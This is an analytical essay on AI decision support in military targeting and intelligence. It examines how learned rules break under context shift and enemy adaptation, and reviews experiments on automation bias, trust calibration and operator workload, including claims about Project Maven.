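Suppose the captain advises a strike on the halted column, the brigade destroys it, and no artillery fires from the village the next day. The staff may conclude that the captain was right, although there would also have been no artillery fire if the trucks had been carrying fuel. They may be unable to check the wreckage because it is behind enemy lines. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his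 hands between patients, and so infected those he suspected. The strike is misleading in a similar way, because it destroys evidence that might have proved the captain wrong. If the staff then record an artillery column destroyed, a model trained on their records will learn a guess as if it were a fact.

Some military tasks give much better feedback than others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. This is plausible because a photo interpreter can often find out whether an object was a tank, while an analyst may never learn what an enemy commander intended. The major could be excellent at identifying vehicles and poor at predicting what they will do, yet feel equally sure about both. A system trained on the major's judgements would need to be tested separately on each task.

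### How a good rule goes wrong

Systems that learn from past wars also have few examples to learn from. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) contrasts this with weather forecasting, which has vast numbers of accurate measurements and well-understood physics. Events such as uprisings number in the hundreds at most, and enemies hide their most valuable equipment. The data are also skewed, since one sensor may flood the system with reports from a single area, while units with poor communications may not report their own positions accurately. Simulated data can help with missiles and tanks, because engineers understand and can test their physics, but they are much less useful for predicting how people will behave.

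Even a rule based on good data can fail later. Take the major's rule that a spread-out ammunition column is probably preparing an artillery position. Suppose the brigade recorded 100 halted ammunition columns and later established what each was doing. Forty were preparing artillery positions, and 36 of those had spread out. Only nine of the other 60 had. The rule would have given 45 warnings, 36 of them correct, which is 80 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

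The rule can fail when a new case differs from the recorded ones. CSET points out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. Suppose every column in the brigade's records had halted in open farmland, but tonight's village is on a narrow mountain road where trucks can only stop in a line, so any column would look spread out. The rule still works on farmland and needs only an extra condition, which the major never thought to state because every column the major had seen had room to park closer together.

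The rule can also fail because the facts have changed. Suppose small attack drones become common and drivers of all kinds learn to keep their vehicles spread out. Now 54 of the 60 harmless columns spread out too, so the rule gives 90 warnings, of which only 36 are correct. That is 40 per cent, the same as the share of all halted ammunition columns that are preparing an artillery position, so a warning no longer helps. The rule still catches 36 of the 40 artillery columns, so a staff that looked only for missed attacks wouldn't notice the problem. Simple facts go out of date too, as press reports say happened before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

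Finally, the enemy may learn the rule. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that statistical learning assumes future data will resemble the training data, and that intelligent enemies deliberately break that assumption. Suppose the enemy notices that spread-out columns get hit and starts hiding its artillery columns close together under trees. If only four of the 40 still spread out, the rule gives 58 warnings, of which four (about 7 per cent) are correct. The enemy could also use the rule to choose the brigade's targets, by parking old trucks along a track as bait.

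New records would fix the problem with drones, but they would help against a learning enemy only until it changed its habits again. CEPA, a think tank, argues that a simple change can disrupt a data-driven system for long enough to give an enemy an opening. But changing habits can also make an enemy more vulnerable, since trucks parked close together are easier to destroy. Physical needs also remain, because guns need ammunition however the enemy hides it. Rules about these needs should therefore last longer than rules about how an enemy usually behaves.

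The captain would be less likely to misuse the rule if the screen showed where it came from. Probasco and colleagues distinguish between predicting a 90 per cent chance of an uprising and reporting that unrest followed in 90 per cent of cases with the same indicators. Instead of "80 per cent chance of artillery", the captain could read that 36 of 45 similar columns, all observed on farmland before drones were common, were preparing artillery positions.

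### Pfaff's measures of fit

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) asks how commanders could tell whether such a system still suits its surroundings. He accepts past reliability as a reason to trust software that identifies tanks, because people can check the image. It is a weaker reason to trust plans and forecasts, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on wrong reasoning may succeed. He would instead assess how well the people, data and software together fit their environment, and he distinguishes three kinds of fit.

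Representational fit is how well the system shows what is there, including how uncertain it is. One of Pfaff's proposed measures is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The major's rule started with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9, for a score of 0.85. After drones spread, its precision fell to 0.4 and its score to 0.55. Once the enemy adapted, the score fell to 0.08.

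Inferential fit is how well supported the system's explanations are. Officers would list rival explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score each against the evidence. They would also check whether the system's explanation contradicts what they know from elsewhere, and whether it is strong enough to justify acting, given the risk the commander will accept. In the captain's case, fear of drones would explain the spacing just as well as artillery does, which should lower confidence in the warning.

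Adaptive fit is how well the system supports good decisions and improves as results come in. Staffs would redo all the scores in each cycle of operations and watch the trend. Pfaff warns that without feedback, a system's picture of the world drifts from reality.

Pfaff proposes these methods but does not report any trials of them. The F1 score can be calculated only if someone finds out what each column was really doing, which is often impossible after a strike. The scores for rival explanations depend on officers' judgement, so a mistaken belief they all share could score well. Repeated measurement is still better than a single test before the system enters service, because the major's rule would have passed that test.

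### People are biased and inconsistent too

A machine's failure on a new case does not mean a person would have succeeded. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing each one, he felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident.

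Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas and other mechanical methods beat human experts in 63 of the studies, and the experts did better in eight. The other 65 showed no difference. Much of the advantage came from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days.

In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician that estimated how much weight they gave to each part of the test. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. At least on cases like those it had learned from, a system trained on a major's decisions could therefore outperform the major, because it would not get tired or distracted.

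Gerras and Hill went further in a 2024 series for *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, where they argued that AI is on course to make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders. According to *Beyond Intuition* (2024), a *War Room* podcast about the series, they reject the belief that human intuition is indispensable.

They may be right about some tasks, but Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for a useful algorithm: the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Bank lending meets these requirements well because the bank knows the applicant's income, eventually learns whether the customer repaid, and has many earlier loans to compare. Predicting what a halted column will do meets them much less well, particularly since the enemy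 is trying to make the algorithm obsolete.

People can also fail badly when a situation is new. Klein and colleagues describe a fire at an oil and gas pumping station, where a ruptured tank produced a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The fire chiefs came from small towns, and decades of experience with house fires had not prepared them for it. They had little foam and no water on site, and spent two days trying to work out what to do, but they did at least recognise that the fire was beyond their expertise. They contained it after seven days, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and immediately saw what was needed.

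Kahneman and Klein regard this ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a sign of real expertise. It is perhaps the best argument for keeping an experienced person involved, but it is not a dependable safeguard, because people who lack the relevant skill usually don't know they lack it.

### Using AI to support intuition

The philosopher Karina Vold asks how AI might strengthen commanders' judgement when they advise a government on whether to go to war. In an earlier study, 30 serving and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers said they relied on professional judgement, discretion and intuition in planning. Vold concentrates on intuition and suggests three uses of AI. She does not endorse deploying them, and leaves readers to weigh the benefits against the risks.

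One use of AI decision support is to narrow down courses of action. US Army guidance allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one, often chosen by intuition. Software could rank the options by terrain, weather, forces and the presence of civilians, and the commander would treat the ranking as one more piece of evidence. Software could also help commanders picture the situation, for example with diagrams that show how the important parts are related. Vold also suggests wearable devices that warn commanders when they are exhausted or under stress, though she would want their use to be voluntary because they collect personal data.

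Klein's research favours the diagrams over the rankings. He and his colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would ignore aids that offered options or make worse decisions with them, but that aids that improved their understanding of the situation would help. This was a hypothesis based on interviews, and it predates modern AI. But it fits how the fire commanders they studied worked, since they seldom lacked an option and mostly needed to know what kind of fire they were facing.

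Vold is also more optimistic than CSET about data on a country's own forces. She expects it to be accurate and easy to obtain, while CSET observes that commanders struggle to get it. Both could be right, because a defence ministry probably knows how many tanks it owns, but a brigade in the middle of a battle may not know how many of its tanks still work.

### Do models that learn from examples escape these limits?

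Models that learn from examples avoid one major problem with written rules. Officers can label cases instead of defining a word like "flank", which gave the officers who tested SHAKEN a lot of trouble.

But such a model still leaves out whatever nobody recorded, like the radio message in the missile-defence example. Better sensors can reduce this problem, and some detect things people cannot, such as heat behind a wall.

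Models can also learn from simulated practice instead of copying experts. Ogîgău-Neamțiu describes an AI system from Heron Systems that beat human F-16 pilots in simulated combat with tactics that pilots had not thought of. He warns that tactics learned this way may depend on perfect sensor information or on gaps in the simulator's physics. They may also be hard for people to check. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI system's strategies are, the less commanders will understand them.

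SCSP's *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025) mentions reports that commercial AI systems predicted events leading up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Such warnings would be valuable, but a correct one is weak evidence of reliability without knowing how often the systems gave false alarms.

Language models have a further advantage over both written rules and older learning systems. Given a report that all enemy drivers now keep their distance because of drones, a language model can infer that spacing no longer indicates artillery. General-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since CSET published its warnings about context shifts in 2025, so those warnings may be too pessimistic for the newest systems. But even a system that reasons well needs someone to notice the change and report it, and it has to find that report among thousands of older ones that contradict it.

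There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. CSET and Ogîgău-Neamțiu argue from how statistical models work. Neither measured how well a military system performed after an enemy had changed its tactics, and neither did the recent US Air Force experiment. In a more informative test, a model and a group of experienced officers would receive the same records from one phase of a war, then judge cases from the next phase. Investigators would have independently established the outcomes of those cases.

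## Do users trust the advice too much or too little?

Even if a system handles change well, its user must be able to tell when to believe it. Someone who trusts it too much can make errors of commission, by following wrong advice, and errors of omission, by missing something because the system did not flag it. It is an error of commission if the screen shows "artillery preparation" and the captain recommends striking what turns out to be a fuel convoy. If the system flags the trucks but not the villagers climbing into them, and the captain never looks at the video because no alert appeared, the captain has made an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because there is no bad recommendation to point to.

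Users can get worse at catching a system's errors as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong (all numbers here are invented). Its users expect mistakes, so they check carefully and catch 15, which leaves five. An update then cuts the wrong recommendations to 10. The users now see few mistakes, check less and catch only two, so eight get through. A large enough improvement would still reduce the number that get through, since a system that made only four errors could let through four at most. But suppose the enemy changes its habits and the system starts to get 40 in 100 wrong. Users who now caught only one error in five would let 32 through, compared with 10 if they still caught three in four.

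A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this to mean that accuracy itself encourages the bias. But consistency might be the cause instead, since people who see a system's accuracy rise and fall have a reason to keep watching it.

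### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied whether future officers make more errors of commission than other people. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were no older than 25 and had attended university.

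Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each. The last five were harder, and some of them hid one of the three features completely. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

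| Share of rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, all advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

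Cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public (p < .001). This holds for both sets of figures in the paper, although the summary tables give higher rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both groups treated the algorithm much as they treated the human analyst. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (p < .001), while the description hardly affected the public.

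The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 20 of 516 rounds, and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (p < .001). Those totals appear to include rounds with correct advice, so the risk when the advice was wrong was about twice as high. In a statistical model that allowed for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, this risk was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

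The researchers also conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, because people failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the researchers write that they kept only rounds in which it contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets faced 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine of those came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520. The analysis covers 516, almost all of them. If half of the 516 had correct advice, cadets were counted as rejecting it in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. But cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so in most of those 229 rounds they probably already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure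 cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of advice. The cadets did have more considered views of AI than the public. They were more likely to see beneficial uses for it, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public clearly agreed.

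However, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicted automation bias in the researchers' model. Something about the West Point group made a difference, possibly the academy's selection of students, the effort they put in or a general reluctance to change an answer. The students were also better at the task than the public, who scored only 52 per cent in practice, little better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but practice scores did not significantly predict the bias either, so this may not be the explanation.

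Horowitz and Kahn's original study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), makes the explanation based on AI experience look even weaker. In its larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, people switched their answers most often on the advice of a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm than for the human, perhaps because they expected less of a half-trained person than of a half-trained machine. People also switched more in harder rounds and less if they had done well in practice.

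The curve in the title describes the effect of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, which Horowitz and Kahn combined into an index from 0 to 1. As the index rose, people became more likely to change their answers on AI advice, up to a peak, and then less likely. The figures in their model put that peak at about 0.42, well above the average score of 0.23. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Kahn and her co-authors place the cadets further along the curve, towards accurate judgement. But the cadets averaged 0.41, almost exactly at the peak, where the curve predicts that people will change their answers most often. The two studies weighted the index differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that the cadets had learned enough to stop being overconfident.

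The experiment has other limits. The cadets were volunteers who had not yet led troops, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, with no danger and no consequences for a wrong answer. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers. The advice was also right only about half the time, and participants got no feedback on it after the practice rounds. CADET's users stopped checking its plans after months in which it was nearly always right, and the cadets had no chance to develop that kind of confidence. The experiment therefore measures how people treat an unfamiliar adviser, and the danger of trusting it too much may be greater once they are used to it.

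### Experiments with soldiers and targeting software

In a larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Schneier (2026) reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

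*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky and his colleagues in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. His main complaint is that legal and ethical scholars keep repeating the claim that people rubber-stamp AI targets, which risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

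That is a fair criticism, and the study has a big advantage over the West Point experiment because its participants were military personnel using a realistic targeting display. But comparing software with human analysts cannot show whether people trust either too much. Suppose only 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and people approve 70 when an analyst proposes them and 60 when software does. They are warier of the software, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes. Preferring the analyst is also a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable.

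One of Schneier's readers contrasted the result with reports that Israeli operators approved targets from Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and her co-authors think those early reports were probably wrong. Even if they were right, operators who don't trust the software much can still approve a target quickly because of their orders or workload. Another reader, summarising the study, noted that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy. The decision can therefore depend on the officer's attitudes as well as on the quality of the advice.

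*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a more physical test held in 2024. In it, 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and moved a crosshair with a mouse to shoot or hold fire. Their orders allowed them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. The stranger might carry a rifle or a camera in one series of films, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some films had labels like those produced by AI object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

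Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision, but what the stranger carried often did. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves, and that the briefing may have encouraged this by warning them that labels could be wrong. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they can see.

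A cadet who sees a rifle does not need a label, but the captain in the brigade headquarters cannot see why the column has halted, and the software's answer may be the only one available within ten minutes. The experiments with aircraft and films suggest that people often keep their own view when they have one, but they provide much less evidence about people who have no view of their own.

### What officers say they trust

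Surveys measure how much trust officers say they have, which may differ from how they act at a console. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The US military will choose its generals and admirals from among these senior officers. Each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary AI technologies used in a large war. The technologies varied at random in nine respects, including purpose, precision, degree of human control and number of civilian deaths.

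On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers trusted technologies with shared control (0.68) more than fully autonomous (0.59) or manually operated ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 at the highest number of deaths compared with the lowest. Adoption by Russia or China did not raise officers' trust in a technology.

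These answers don't suggest uncritical faith in machines. But Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and some of the answers seem to reflect something other than expected reliability. An officer could believe a targeting system's correct prediction that a strike will kill 1,000 civilians and still refuse to use the system. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the scenario described army forces adopting a new technology. He suggests that scholars who doubt the connection could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

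Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies ...* that officers can also approve technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. An armed force therefore can't learn whether its officers trust a system by counting how often they approve its use.

### What trust calibration means

Researchers usually call the aim trust calibration, which means matching people's trust in a system to its trustworthiness. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the idea to research on industrial automation, where operators had to know when to rely on their tools. Researchers typically test calibration by varying a system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it.

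Users need to know which recommendations to reject, and having the right average level of trust does not ensure that they do. Suppose software labels vehicles as friendly or enemy and is right 80 times in 100. A user who always follows it gets 80 right. A second user follows it in a random 80 cases and picks the opposite label in the other 20. This user's rate of agreement matches the software's accuracy, but they get only 68 right, 64 by following and four by rejecting. A third user, who rejects just 15 labels, 12 of them wrong, gets 89 right. A useful test therefore has to record both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

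Benk and Sokol object that calibration makes sense only when someone can establish whether the advice was right. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. Calibration would have checked only whether to trust the tool about the distance, and on that question it deserved trust. The hiker might have done better to ask about shelter, wait for the fog to clear or turn back.

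They distinguish three levels at which AI could help: choosing among the options, choosing how to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. Most research on trust concerns advice about which option to choose. They would like people and software to work out together what is uncertain at each level. They admit this would be harder to evaluate, because people tend to judge a decision by its result and would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

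Military advice includes both identifying vehicles and recommending plans. Pfaff argues that past reliability is a better reason to trust software for the first task than for the second. But a captain who has learned to trust the software's identification of vehicles may also trust its recommendation to strike, even though there may be no comparable record for such recommendations.

### Do the remedies work?

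A common proposal is to have people form their own view before they see the advice. The aircraft experiment worked this way, and both groups usually kept their first answers. This would protect against wrong advice, but it could also make people slower to accept correct advice. The experiment did not include a group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much the order matters. Judging first also takes time. The captain could reasonably do it for one column of trucks in ten minutes, but not for 50 alerts an hour.

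Judging first could also reduce errors of omission. If the captain has to write down who is in the village before seeing the system's summary, the captain has to look at the video whether or not an alert appears. This seems plausible, but neither the aircraft experiment nor the Australian one tested it.

Another remedy is to show users how uncertain the advice is. The cadets' response to the description of their adviser suggests that some users would take notice. But chance decided whether each recommendation in the experiment was right, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets would have responded to the claim of reliability whether or not it was true. A display of uncertainty could therefore mislead users about how much to trust the advice if the figures come from conditions that no longer apply. The public barely responded to the same description,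 which suggests that some users may not take in the information at all.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, the researchers report, led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But explanations that raise approval of the software's strikes help only if people approve more of the good ones. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

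A button that opens the drone video at the moment the software identified the column as artillery might therefore help the captain more than a paragraph explaining the identification. The captain can use the video to find out that the recommendation is wrong, whereas the paragraph makes it more persuasive.

Training on known failures should help people decide which advice to reject, but it has to be specific. The Australian cadets were told that the labels could be wrong, and apparently ignored them all, whether right or wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* also cites research showing that people distrust a system more after it has failed once, even if it is normally very reliable. A trainer who shows officers only the system's mistakes may therefore make them ignore it. It would be more useful to teach them, for example, that the software identifies halted columns well on open farmland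 and badly on narrow mountain roads, then test them on a mixture of both. If the training works, they should reject more of the advice about mountain roads but no more of the advice about farmland.

None of this will help much if the organisation punishes people for using their judgement. Kahn and her co-authors point out that procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with senior leaders rather than a biased operator. Dobos and colleagues also describe "moral buffering", where people defer to a machine because sharing responsibility with it protects them from guilt if things go wrong. In *Trust in AI* (2022), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill consider trust across the whole organisation the hardest kind to build and arguably the most critical. If the captain expects to be blamed for every target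 missed after overruling the software, but not for bad strikes the software recommended, training in healthy scepticism is unlikely to change much.

### Right advice for the wrong reasons

A user can also agree with advice and still have a reason to distrust it. Park and colleagues separated what an AI adviser recommends from the values it appeals to. They recruited 121 adults in the United States and Britain, measured their values with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children.

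Each participant saw three advisers. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the family time because being present matters to children. The second made the same recommendation for a reason that didn't fit the person's values, which was that staying flexible now would leave the person free to take a bigger job later. The third gave a reason that did fit those values, that extra money would help to care for the children, but recommended the promotion, which didn't fit them.

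When participants chose which adviser to consult, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40 per cent of choices). That was about 10 percentage points more than for the adviser that shared only their decision, and about eight more than for the one that shared both. Some participants may have wanted advice that was based on the same concerns as their own but could show them another side of the question.

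When participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preference between the fully matching adviser and the one that shared only their reasons shifted by about 13 points towards the full match, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. They were also more cautious when the AI had more control. They chose to have no adviser in 12 per cent of choices about a consultation and in 38 per cent of choices about letting the AI act on their behalf.

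The participants were civilians answering questions about ordinary life. The researchers used each person's questionnaire to infer which decision matched their values, and some participants may have disagreed with the result. The study measured preference, so it cannot show whether anyone chose the better adviser. But it complicates the findings from DARPA's In the Moment programme, where medics put more trust in decision-makers that resembled them. People consulting an adviser may value shared reasons more than a shared conclusion, and may still be unwilling to let that adviser act alone.

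The software's reasons matter to the captain because they affect what it will recommend next. Suppose the captain wants to wait because there may be villagers in the trucks, while the software recommends waiting only because the brigade's guns are short of ammunition. Because they agree, the decision would be recorded as a success for the system. But once the guns have more ammunition, the software will recommend a strike, even if the villagers are still there.

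## Does decision support reduce the load on operators or add to it?

Checking the reasons behind a recommendation takes time, and the captain in the brigade headquarters has only ten minutes. Software can save the captain time by collecting the information needed, but it can also take up time by adding more to check.

Before anyone can judge what the halted trucks are doing, someone has to find the drone video, the reports on the enemy unit and the positions of friendly guns. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in 2026 that this kind of gathering used to take 97 per cent of the time, leaving 3 per cent for analysis, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. His figures are recollections rather than measurements, but people clearly couldn't keep up with some of the material. In 2022,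 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites.

Every recommendation takes operators time to judge, however easily the software produced it. In an invented example, a team of 20 people handles 30 possible targets an hour. Each target takes 34 minutes of gathering information and six minutes of judging, so every hour the team does 17 person-hours of gathering and three of judging. A new system then does all the gathering and proposes 200 targets an hour. Judging them at six minutes each takes 20 person-hours, so the team is as busy as before but does almost seven times as much judging. If the system proposed only 30 targets an hour, the team would have 17 person-hours to spare every hour.

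Some systems have not even reduced the work of gathering information. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, observed that systems meant to help commanders often increased their burden, because they were complex and left people to combine, compare and remember what appeared on the screens. CADET's users had a similar problem with its huge tables. *Decisions, decisions and even more decisions* describes a live field trial of a digital support system for land warfare, in which researchers found that decisions became harder, slower and more prone to error. Flaws in the system sometimes gave users extra decisions.

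### How many seconds does each recommendation get?

If a team does nothing but review recommendations, the average time for each one is:

seconds per recommendation = 3,600 × reviewers ÷ recommendations per hour

| Recommendations per hour | 20 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 200 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 1,000 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |

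An army that expects software to save staff will tend to have more recommendations to review and fewer people to review them, which moves it down and to the right in this table. Going from 40 recommendations and 20 reviewers to 1,000 recommendations and five reviewers cuts the review time for each recommendation from half an hour to 18 seconds. The real times would be lower, because reviewers also take breaks, answer questions and hand over to the next shift. If one commander had to approve all 1,000, each would get 3.6 seconds.

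Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that US Army leaders hope Maven will help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. She does not say how many people would share the work. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking 1,000 decisions in an hour would require 100 people doing nothing else.

### Did 20 people match a staff of 2,000?

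According to Probasco's CSET brief, about 20 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this often-quoted comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise in June 2023. She does not define "performance", which could mean, for example, targets handled per hour or the time from finding a target to firing at it. Nor does she compare how often the two groups chose the wrong target or misjudged the danger to civilians. The general who championed the project assessed its progress by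 targeting efficiency. CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting without lowering the quality of judgement, but it does not compare quality either.

The figure of 2,000 is doubtful too. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an article Orban wrote for the US Air Force during the war, describes the cell as a team of 25. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a collection of official US Air Force statistics, lists 1,966 staff for the entire air operations centre in which the cell worked, so the figure probably counts the whole centre. The centre directed more than 41,000 flights in 30 days, including refuelling and transport, so most of its staff can't have spent their time on urgent targets.

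Comparing 20 people with 25 would be unfair to Maven because, as Orban notes, the 25 worked with the centre's other planners before any attack went ahead. But the 20 soldiers presumably had outside help too, for example from whoever supplied their satellite images. Without a list of the tasks each group did itself, nobody can calculate how many staff Maven saved.

The pace in 2003 was also slower than the pace army leaders now hope for. The air force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which it defined as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other mobile or important targets. Those 842 missions took place over 720 hours, an average of about 1.2 an hour, though the busiest hours must have been well above that. The cell considered more targets than it struck, so this rate is not directly comparable with 1,000 decisions an hour, but the earlier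 staff could spend much longer on each strike. They spent some of that time protecting civilians. According to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), the team had to estimate the risk to civilians and civilian property before each strike, then look for ways to remove or reduce it, such as using a different weapon.

Joe O'Callaghan, the army colonel who led Maven's development in the corps, has claimed a smaller saving. He said on a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which cites The Economist. Planning a war and handling urgent targets are different tasks, so both claims could be true. Neither claim shows whether the remaining people had a heavier or lighter load than those they replaced.

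### An experiment on intelligence analysis

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, published in a Frontiers journal, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of people's work with and without AI. They recruited 30 German soldiers on a master's course in intelligence and excluded one for technical reasons. They randomly assigned participants to work with AI tools (14 people) or without them (15).

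Both groups had the same 50 news articles and half an hour to brief an imaginary commander on the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were distractions that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The AI group could ask full questions and get answers with sources, and had automatic summaries and labels for people, places, organisations and times. The other group had an ordinary keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph.

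The participants spent 25 minutes answering factual and analytical questions, each with at least one source. The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the others 11.5 (p = .007). The researchers based the marking scheme on the answers of seven experienced analysts, who had no AI and no time limit and took an average of three hours and 49 minutes.

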